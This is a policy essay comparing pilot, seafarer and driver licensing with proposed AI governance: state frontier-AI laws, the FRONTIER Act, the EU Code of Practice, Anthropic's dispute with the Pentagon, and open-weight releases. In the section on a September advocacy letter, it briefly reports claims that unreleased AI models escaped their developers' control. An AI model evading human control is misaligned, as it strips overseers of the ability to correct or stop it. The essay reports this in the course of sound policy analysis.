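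Identical laws would still produce different requirements, because each developer writes its own framework. New York's law, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but does not set those thresholds. One company might add safeguards when a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and another only when it can help an expert. Illinois's auditors would check whether each company had followed its own framework.

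AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for giving companies discretion, but more discretion will make the requirements less uniform.

### Pilots

Pilots' licences have had international minimum requirements since 1948. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets them in Annex 1 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. National authorities examine the pilots and issue the licences. A commercial pilot must be at least 18 and have flown for 200 hours, or 150 on an approved course. The highest licence, which an airline captain needs, requires 1,500 hours of flying.

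If a country's requirements meet the minimum, other members must recognise the licences it issues for aircraft on its own register. An Irish pilot can therefore fly an Irish aircraft to Brazil without sitting a Brazilian exam, but needs a licence or approval from Brazil to fly a Brazilian aircraft.

International rules set minimum requirements for airline pilots, but countries can demand more. Since 2013 the United States has generally required airline co-pilots, as well as captains, to have 1,500 flight hours, with reductions for military pilots and some graduates. A co-pilot with about 200 hours can land a European airliner in New York but could not get the same job with an American airline.

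The treaty also lets a country fall below a standard it finds impracticable, as long as it tells ICAO, which informs the other countries. This is called filing a difference. The authority must write on a pilot's licence any way the holder falls short of the international standard, and the pilot then needs permission from each foreign country on the route. Many governments file late or not at all, so the public record of differences is incomplete.

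Countries can also test the same written standard with very different exams. ICAO introduced a six-level scale for the English that pilots and controllers use on the radio, with level 4 as the minimum for international flights. It let countries choose their own tests. Alderson (2010), in *A survey of aviation English tests*, asked testing organisations for evidence that their tests worked and concluded that several of the tests deserved little confidence, so a level 4 from one country might not mean the same as one from another.

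ICAO began auditing all its members in 1999. Its auditors work through hundreds of questions about a country's laws, inspectors, licensing and other safety work, and calculate

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

ICAO publishes the scores and identifies countries with what it calls significant safety concerns. The world average has been roughly 70% in recent years, so after more than seventy years of common standards, the average country still fails about three questions in ten. Many of these questions concern paperwork or staffing rather than the skill of the country's pilots.

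Failures in a country's pilot licensing can lead foreign regulators to restrict its airlines, as happened to Pakistan. In June 2020 the country's aviation minister said that 262 pilots were suspected of having someone else sit their exams. A Pakistani inquiry, not an ICAO audit, had found this. Within days, the EU's aviation safety agency suspended the national airline's permission to fly to Europe, partly because it doubted that Pakistan was overseeing its airlines properly. The United States then downgraded Pakistan's safety rating. The European suspension lasted until November 2024 and also hurt pilots who had passed their exams honestly.

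### Ships' officers

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, has a similar treaty on standards of training, certification and watchkeeping (STCW) for ships' crews. Countries adopted it in 1978, and it took effect in 1984. It was the first worldwide set of minimum requirements for seafarers, but the results were uneven. Many of its provisions required training only "to the satisfaction of the Administration", meaning the government that issued the certificate. A government could therefore accept low standards, and the IMO had no power to check.

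In 1995 the members rewrote the technical rules. The new code has tables that list, for each job on board, what an officer must know and be able to do, how to demonstrate each skill and how an examiner should judge it. Examiners no longer have to invent their own test of whether an officer can keep a safe watch on the bridge.

The revision also introduced checks on governments. Each country had to send the IMO details of its laws, courses and examinations for review by a panel of experts, and arrange an independent evaluation at least every five years. In late 2000 the IMO published its first "white list" of 71 countries that had shown they were giving full effect to the treaty. A shipping company that hired officers from a country not on the list risked more inspections, and other governments could refuse to accept those officers' certificates for work on their own ships.

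Port inspectors can examine certificates and, after a collision or other warning sign, check whether the crew can do their jobs. They can detain a dangerous ship until its owner fixes the problems. The treaty requires them to treat ships from countries that haven't joined no more favourably than ships from those that have, which removes one advantage of staying out.

The white list later grew to well over 100 countries, and a country's place on it is weak evidence of the quality of any individual college, because the reviewers worked mainly from documents. The EU therefore sends its own inspectors. They found repeated problems with training in the Philippines, one of the world's largest suppliers of seafarers, and the European Commission warned that it might stop recognising the country's certificates. About 50,000 Filipino officers worked on EU-flagged ships. In March 2023, after the Philippines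 made substantial reforms, the Commission decided to keep recognising the certificates.

### Drivers and computer users

Two treaties, signed in Geneva in 1949 and Vienna in 1968, let visitors drive on a foreign licence. An international driving permit is mainly a standard translation of the driver's licence, and getting one requires no driving test. The Vienna treaty requires countries to check that new drivers have the necessary knowledge and skill, but each country writes its own exam and no international auditor reviews it. The United States joined only the Geneva treaty. China joined neither and requires visitors to get a Chinese licence, which can be temporary.

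Governments let people drive on foreign licences for a few months, even where the requirements differ from their own, but they often apply stricter checks when a driver settles. Germany exchanges licences from some American states without a test, requires a theory test for licences from others, and requires both theory and practical tests for the rest. An American who moves to Britain has to pass the British test within a year to keep driving.

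The International Computer Driving Licence (ICDL), which began in Europe in the 1990s, is closer than the driving permit to what the AI Driver's Licence post proposes. A private foundation in Dublin writes the syllabus, which includes topics such as using spreadsheets and working safely online, and national operators approve test centres. More than 16 million people have taken part. The foundation can keep the syllabus the same because it owns the name, can withdraw an operator's right to award the certificate, and doesn't need any parliament to adopt the syllabus. But nobody needs an ICDL to use a computer. If governments made it compulsory, they would probably want a say in the syllabus.

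### Audits, published failures and refused entry

| Scheme | Who checks the issuers | What can happen to a careless issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | ICAO, the United States and the EU | Its airlines lose foreign routes |
| Ships' officers | Expert panels for the IMO, and EU inspectors | Other countries reject its certificates or inspect its ships more often |
| Drivers | Nobody internationally | Little, until its drivers settle abroad |
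| ICDL | The foundation | The operator loses the right to use the name |

The history of STCW is the best evidence that a common text isn't enough to keep requirements the same everywhere. The earlier version of the treaty produced uneven results, and the organisation responsible for it then had to add checks. The 1995 revision introduced the reviews and the white list but also made the requirements more precise, so the history doesn't show how much each change contributed.

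The audits also got much of their force from refusals of entry, which did not come from ICAO or the IMO. ICAO can publish a poor score, but the airline loses money when Europe or the United States closes a route. Refusing entry works well against Pakistan or the Philippines, whose airlines and seafarers need those markets, but few countries could realistically shut out the United States. A central body for AI would therefore depend on a few large markets to keep its requirements uniform, and it would have the most difficulty enforcing the requirements in those same markets.

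### When the model crosses the border

Inspectors can check aircraft when they land and ships when they dock. But many AI models are available online, as Trager and colleagues point out, so a person in one country can use a model in another with no physical arrival to inspect.

When a model runs on a company's own servers, a state can place conditions on its deployer instead of inspecting the model at the border. New York's law applies to models that operate even partly in the state, wherever their developers are based. A large frontier developer may not deploy a model there without filing a statement about its ownership and contacts and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This is a weak condition because no official judges the model, but it gives the state a checkpoint similar to a port of entry. Illinois also requires an ownership statement, which developers must renew every year,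 while New York normally requires renewal every two years.

A company that wants to stay in a market will usually respond to a threat of exclusion. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy at the end of March 2023, after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy controls. While the service was withdrawn, determined users could still reach it through a virtual private network, which hides their location, so excluding an AI service from a country is harder to enforce than barring a ship from a port.

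User licences would need a similar check. If the hospital hired a foreign testing firm whose staff were licensed in their own country, Anthropic or OpenAI could accept those licences only if that country's examiners had passed a recent audit. Otherwise an extortionist would apply wherever the exam was easiest, much as shipowners have registered vessels in countries with lax rules. The companies would all have to use the same list of approved countries, because he could get access through any one company that accepted licences from everywhere.

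The comparison fails for open-weight models. Inspectors can't reach a copy on the extortionist's own computer as they can a ship in port, so no later inspection can correct a bad decision to publish the model. Aviation can tolerate authorities that score 70% partly because a badly trained crew is on only one aircraft at a time and other countries can turn it away. Once one country has approved the release of a dangerous model's weights, they are available in every other country. International requirements for such releases would therefore need to be more uniform than those for pilots, although there would be weaker means of keeping them uniform.

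### The case for different requirements

A mistake in a uniform requirement applies everywhere the requirement does. The three state laws may already share one. In all of them, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a gang stole the weights of a model that was good at hacking, the developer would not have to report the theft under that clause until somebody was hurt, and by then the gang could have copied the model many times. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws also require developers to report incidents without saying what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep.

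Some simple arithmetic shows when a shared mistake is worse than scattered ones. Suppose that anyone who writes requirements has a 5% chance of making a serious error. If a central body writes them for twenty countries, there is a 5% chance that all twenty get it wrong together. If the countries write their own and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

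On average, one country has a bad requirement under either arrangement. Separate rules make it much more likely that at least one country has a bad requirement, but much less likely that all of them do.

A failure in one country's approval of open-weight releases is nearly as bad as a failure in every country's, which favours a centrally set minimum. With user licences, a failure in every country is usually worse than a failure in one. If one country wrongly required a certificate that few security engineers held, its hospitals would suffer, but hospitals in neighbouring countries would still have their tools, and officials could see that the certificate was unnecessary. However, countries copy from one another, so their errors would not be fully independent, and separate rules would offer less protection than the calculation suggests.

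Different rules also let governments learn from one another. CSIS describes American states as test beds for AI policy. California and New York both considered compulsory audits and dropped them. New York dropped its provision during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its audit requirement and will be trying out audits in 2028, which none of the three states would be doing if they had needed to agree on one text in 2025.

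In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) present California's law as a source of evidence for later federal policy. Some of that evidence should come from the state's first annual report on serious incidents, which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

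These reports will be a poor way to compare the three states' rules, however, because the states regulate the same handful of developers. If Illinois's audits make OpenAI more careful, Californians will benefit as well, and a comparison of the two states will show no difference. The New York and Illinois reports will also combine and anonymise incidents, so outsiders may not be able to tell which company had them.

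Experiments can also do harm. An article in Lawfare warns that misguided early rules could have lasting effects on AI, partly by favouring established companies that can afford to comply. The warning is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to an international rule, which would have the same effect in more places and take longer to repeal.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Pilots' licences show that a common rule can set a minimum without preventing stricter requirements, since the United States kept its 1,500-hour requirement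 and still accepts foreign crews with far fewer hours. The Illinois law similarly lets a developer follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's only if the federal standard is about as strict and includes audits at least as rigorous.

Governments could learn more from different user licences than from different rules for developers, because each country has its own hospitals and engineers. One country might require a background check, while a similar country requires only a course and an exam. After two years, they could compare how many defenders gave up on applying and how many licence holders misused a model.

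## Who answers for the requirements and who can enforce them

A country that tries out a user licence may refuse people who should qualify, and its hospitals will then want the requirements changed. Suppose the hospital engineer cannot get a model because she lacks a certificate that has little to do with her work. Her options then depend on who wrote the rule.

If a company wrote the requirement, a rejected applicant can complain, reapply or try a competitor. She can read the usage policy and the application form, but not the instructions the company's reviewers follow. She also has no say in who runs the company. At Anthropic, a trust meant to represent the public interest chooses most of the board, but the public does not choose the trustees. A court is unlikely to help her, because companies are generally free to choose their customers.

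If an American agency wrote the rule, it normally had to publish a draft, invite comments and answer the important ones. Her hospital could object then and later ask a court to strike the rule down. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which improves the hospital's chances. She can also vote against the president who appointed the officials. But the comment procedure has exceptions for military and foreign affairs, and officials can avoid it by acting informally, as they did when they restricted models in June 2026 without publishing criteria.

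If an ISO committee wrote the rule, she would have to persuade her national standards body to appeal, because only member bodies can do so within ISO. The US member is a private organisation whose leaders voters do not elect. She could still ask her legislature not to adopt the standard.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that dislikes a company's terms has more options than the engineer does. In February 2026, the Pentagon used several of them against Anthropic.

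American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, but it still excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these restrictions as "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor enforce the policy technically.

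In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February, the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

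Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Anthropic was the first American company to receive it, according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company argued that the letter affected only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so an ordinary hospital could keep using it.

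Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied it a fair hearing. She overturned the designation made under the older law and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Her evidence included an email that a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, sent Anthropic the day after the Pentagon formally designated the company a risk, saying that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked.

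The government won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a 2018 law by two votes to one (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That law defines a supply chain risk more broadly, and the majority held that it covers a supplier who designs a product not to perform some function, even with good motives. Anthropic could not switch off a model that the Pentagon was already using, but the court reasoned that the company could build new restrictions into each later version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, not at "honest and upfront enforcement" of a contract (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

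On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands for now.

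Neither court held the Pentagon to terms it had rejected. Judge Lin protected Anthropic from punishment for its views, while the appeals court allowed the government to treat the company's refusal as a security risk. A company's terms therefore bind a state only while the state wants the product enough to accept them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes procurement rules in development that could weaken even this constraint by requiring AI vendors to grant the government irrevocable rights to any lawful use.

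Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" wanted a veto over military operations. This is a fair objection to letting Amodei decide what the army may do. But a mass surveillance programme would have targeted the voters themselves, and a supplier's contract gave them little protection from it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any major AI company had before, but argues that such resistance cannot replace democratic governance. If Americans want a ban on surveillance that survives a change of supplier, Congress has to pass it.

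### The letter of 16 September

While the appeal was pending, twenty organisations asked Congress for something broader. Their letter to Senate leaders, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards for advanced AI. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, groups that agree on little else. They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control, and that companies decide how much their voluntary transparency commitments cover. They also wanted states to keep the right to pass stricter laws.

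The letter is mostly about the companies' failings and contains no evidence that governments would do better. The government that would set the standards had just lost a case for retaliating against a developer. That is a good reason to put the requirements in a public statute, subject to court review, and to leave as little as possible to one secretary's discretion. It is a weaker reason to leave the requirements to the companies, since Judge Lin could overturn Hegseth's order but no court could have overturned a usage policy for carelessness alone.

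### When a private standard becomes part of the law

European judges have had to decide how far a standard written by a private body counts as law. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. A mineral in the stone made it swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The dispute involved a European standard for such stone, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the European Court of Justice whether that court could interpret the standard.

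The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that it could interpret a technical standard written by a private body. It held that the standard was part of EU law because the European Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The judges added that the standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether a supplier had broken its contract.

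If a standard is part of the law, people ought to be able to read it. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free copies of four European standards, three on the safety of toys and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright and sales. In March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. The court did not decide whether the standards could be copyrighted, and ISO and IEC have since sued the Commission over European standards that contain their texts.

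The same reasoning should apply to EN 18286, the first finished standard for the EU's AI Act. A small company that has to follow it in practice can ask to read it for free, and judges can settle what it means. This makes a standards body more accountable than it would be alone, but only where a public authority has given its text legal force. Businesses complained, however, that after the *James Elliott* ruling the Commission checked standards more strictly before publishing references to them, which slowed an already slow process.

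Neither ruling gives the public a say in the drafting. *Bias baked in* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025), a report by a group that campaigns against business lobbying, examined the European committee that writes the AI Act standards. Of the committee's 143 members, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part through European associations, but those associations have no vote in CEN, one of the two bodies behind the committee.

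Many of the members with technical knowledge work for companies, but this does not prove that companies control the result, because national delegations hold the formal vote. However, companies also send people to the national committees that decide how each delegation will vote. A patients' group that wanted strict rules for hospital AI would need to pay somebody to attend meetings for several years, which is much harder for a charity than for Microsoft.

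### Votes for rival states

China and Russia both take part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI, but they have little direct power there. A common objection to an international body is that the two countries would get a vote on what software people elsewhere may use. In a ballot of 32 active members with no other voters, they would need seven allies to block a standard, and 22 to pass one if all the remaining members voted against it.

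A legislature can also refuse to adopt the result. This is a strong reply when a law names a particular edition of a standard. It is weaker when the law automatically adopts the latest edition, because the legislature would then have to notice an unwelcome change and act to stop it. Refusal could also be expensive, because under the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose, a country that rejected the minimum standards would lose its certificate and, as a result, some of its trade.

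Rival states could do more harm by weakening a standard than by imposing one. A delegation might argue for years over how to define a dangerous hacking skill while its country's developers kept publishing models. Starting with a small group of friendly countries would avoid this, but the group would have less authority over other countries.

### Suspensions, fines, prison and lost certificates

A company can suspend a user as soon as it detects misuse, but it rarely goes further. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* finds many examples of people breaking AI companies' terms, but little enforcement apart from some suspended accounts. Suspension is a serious penalty for the hospital engineer, who needs the model for her work and applied in her employer's name, but the extortionist can open another account or steal one.

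Governments can fine developers and deployers, though not always by enough. Suppose that a breach is worth G to a company, the fine is F and the chance of being caught is p. A company that cares only about money will obey if

pF > G

California's law on frontier models allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If the chance of being caught is 50%, this deters only breaches worth less than $500,000 to the developer. The developers with the heaviest duties have annual revenue above $500 million, so even the smallest takes in $500,000 in about nine hours. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, 3% is about eleven days' revenue. With the same chance of being caught, that fine would deter breaches worth up to five and a half days' revenue. Bad publicity is a further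 deterrent in both places.

Prison frightens people who would treat a fine as a business expense. In Britain, a hacker who causes serious damage to human welfare can go to prison for life, but the police have to find and arrest him first. In 2024, the United States charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian accused of running the LockBit extortion gang, and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the length of any sentence may matter little to him.

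A standards body cannot punish anyone. An auditor can withdraw a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if it is willing to lose a paying client. The company may then lose customers who insist on a certificate, but it can still sell to everyone else. Losing a certificate would hurt a security consultant whose clients check for one, but not an extortionist, who does not need one.

### Services based abroad

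A user who dislikes the requirements at home can try a service in another country. Governments have some power over foreign services that want local customers. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in January 2025, the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the Italian app stores.

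This made DeepSeek less convenient to use in Italy, which is probably enough to keep most casual users away. Determined users could still get round the order with a virtual private network. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models, and the order did not affect copies that people had already downloaded or that other companies were running.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on a user's own computer

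Open-weight models are even harder to control. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and its weights became public on 4 November. By early December, it ranked first among open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The published model still scored almost two and a half times as high as its predecessor, which scored 33%.

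Since 4 November, Moonshot has been unable to monitor people who run their own copies or cut them off. Its decision to leave some material out of the training data still affects every copy, and is the only company rule that still applies to these users. A skilled user can undo it by training the model on the missing material. Suing under the licence would be as hard as for any open-weight model, and copyright may not protect a model's weights at all, since no human writes them.

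Governments elsewhere can act against the businesses that make the model easy to use. In 2024, the US Commerce Department used its powers over technology from foreign adversaries to ban sales of antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. It could try something similar with websites that host Kimi or products built on it. Governments could also act through cloud providers. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters and takes up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. Few home computers can hold that, so many people who want to run a model that large have to rent hardware. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Such checks would not catch people who bought their own machines or used a smaller model.

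A government could also make it a crime to possess certain weights, but published software is hard to contain. In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, yet Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996, and the government later relaxed most of the controls. A ban on possession would add to an extortionist's sentence after his arrest, but to enforce it against people who had committed no other crime, the police would have to search private computers. Few voters would accept such searches for a tool that millions of people might use harmlessly.

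| Who wrote the requirement | A model on a domestic company's servers | A foreign service | A downloaded model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that made the model | Can refuse or suspend the user | Same, if the company runs the service | Can limit the model only before publication |
| The user's own government | Can fine the deployer and prosecute the user | Can block the service or fine its local business | Can prosecute the user if the police find him |
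| The government of the developer's country | Same, if it is also the user's government | Can order the service to refuse the user | Can forbid publication, but cannot recall copies |
| A standards body | Needs a law or contract | Needs a law or contract | Needs a law that stops publication |

Only the Chinese government had direct authority over Moonshot before the company published the weights. This weakens the objection to giving rival states a vote. Americans who do not want China to help decide what software they may use are already affected by its decisions about what Chinese companies may publish, and they have no say in those decisions. An agreement on open-weight releases would give China and the United States some influence over each other's rules. Whether it would be worthwhile depends on how well each country could check that the other was complying.

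## Splitting the work between international bodies, private examiners and governments

The AI Driver's Licence post gives each job to a different kind of body, but it still has one international organisation set all the requirements. Other proposals split that task too, between a legislature that states the result it wants and people closer to the technology who decide how to test for it.

### Regulators that compete for customers

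Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe the purest version of this split in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, a government sets outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators whose methods appear able to achieve them. Each AI company must buy regulation from one of these firms, but can choose which one and switch to another. The private regulator writes the detailed rules and checks that its customers follow them. The government measures the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

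Hadfield and Clark expect competition between private regulators to draw money and skilled staff into developing better ways of testing AI. A private regulator could also hold licences from several governments, so a developer that sells in ten countries might deal with one regulator instead of ten agencies. England and Wales already have a similar system for lawyers, in which a public board oversees several approved regulators and a firm that handles wills can choose between some of them.

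The scheme works only if the government can measure outcomes. This is feasible for user licences. If one examiner has approved 50,000 security engineers and 0.1% of them misuse a model each year, there will be about 50 cases a year. A careless rival with the same number of approvals and a rate of 0.3% would have 150, and officials who detected even half of the cases would notice the difference. Outcomes are much harder to measure for release approvals. If developers released ten frontier models a year and each had a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, there would be one disaster every 20 years on average, which is too long for the government to wait to find out which regulator was too lenient.

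Ball's framework for private governance makes participation voluntary. A government commission licenses private bodies, which write safety standards and audit the developers that sign up. Certification protects a developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, unless the developer has been reckless or deceitful. This gives developers a strong incentive to join, but it leaves victims of misuse with less legal recourse. If an extortionist used a certified developer's model to steal a hospital's records, the patients could not sue the developer for ordinary carelessness.

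### How an examiner would work under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a compulsory version in Congress in July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets out the procedure in detail. Fathom (2026), which promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework yet for outside checks on AI.

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the rules for licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs).
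2. An organisation applies with a plan. It lists the benchmarks and methods it will use, how it will make developers correct problems, how it will keep its methods current, and who will do the work.
3. The Under Secretary grants a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts can advise.
4. Each "very large" developer hires a licensed IVO. These are developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.
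5. The IVO gets access to unredacted documents, staff and systems. At least every six months, it reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
6. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the fixes are good enough.

The IVO checks whether the developer's safety measures reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $30 billion in benefits and could cause a disaster costing $2 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1%, because the expected harm is $20 billion, but fails if the chance is 2%, because the expected harm is then $40 billion. Two honest examiners could easily disagree by that much, so an examiner who wanted to please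 a client could easily justify the lower estimate.

An IVO must refer a model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of deciding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but the IVO can spend weeks considering alarming evidence before deciding. The bill uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as Anthropic's draft, but a single incident must reach one of them, so officials could not combine losses from separate attacks on hospitals.

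The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. An order can cover everyone or only certain users, purposes or means of access. The Secretary can make the first order provisional, before completing a full finding. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and show that the evidence supports the order. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate breach could bring up to ten years in prison.

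These powers are stronger than an IVO's, but they have limits that were missing when Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June. Each order would have to state what must happen before the Secretary lifts it. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as foreign espionage, might still try to use export controls.

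The bill does not require anyone to approve a model before its release. A large developer has to register, but only the examiner needs a licence that an official can refuse on the merits. Sexton similarly objects that neither the IVO nor the government has to decide before launch whether to block the model. The MONITOR Act would instead make release depend on approval.

The system would also take time to start. If Congress passed the bill on 1 June 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late November. If the first IVO got its licence three months later, existing very large developers would have until about the end of February 2029 to hire one.

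### What changed from the first draft

The FRONTIER Act revises the safety provisions in its sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan added the emergency orders and cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. They also counted what developers spend, not just what they earn, so a company with huge training costs and few customers could no longer escape the heavier duties. Obernolte's office said in a statement that tying the duties to investment leaves smaller companies free to build new technologies.

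The sponsors also narrowed the clause that overrides state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought this clause would make the draft do more harm than good. The July version would still stop states from imposing new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting requirements on developers. Illinois might therefore lose the audits it plans to start in 2028, although states could keep regulating the people and companies that use AI.

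Some of the changes weakened the proposal. The June draft would have given the government's testing centre, CAISI, $100 million a year, while the July bill has no budget for the new Under Secretary. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill does let members of the public report safety incidents in confidence, but it has no rule against firing an employee who does so. An examiner sees what a developer shows it, so protected employees would be a useful check on both. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

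### The EU's Code of Practice

Europe used the AI Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to divide the work without licensing examiners. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups commented. The European Commission received the final text in July 2025 and then, with the member states, approved it as an adequate way to comply with the Act.

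OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

When a company signs, the Commission focuses on whether it keeps its commitments and can take them into account when setting a fine. Signing does not give the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, is still bound by the Act, but it has to prove its compliance in some other way and can expect more questions.

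Under the safety chapter, a developer must assess four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It writes its own framework, sets the level of risk it will accept, and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model. It must normally also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

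The experts wrote the Code in about ten months, much faster than the European standards bodies have worked, partly because they left the hardest question, how much risk is too much, to the developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside examiner would judge whether the developer's answer was adequate. In the EU, the AI Office makes that judgement, and it needs enough skilled staff to argue with the companies.

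### A government tester or private ones

Sexton compares private examiners with the alternative of having CAISI test each model and decide on its release. CAISI could use classified information more easily than a private firm. It also belongs to the same department as the officials who control exports of AI chips, and everybody would know whom to blame for a bad decision.

Sexton worries that a government tester could delay releases. Developers release models every few months, but American drug regulators can take years to reach a decision. In June 2026 they approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. Sexton also worries about political interference, since a president who controls releases could favour friendly companies. Private examiners might work faster and be harder for the White House to pressure.

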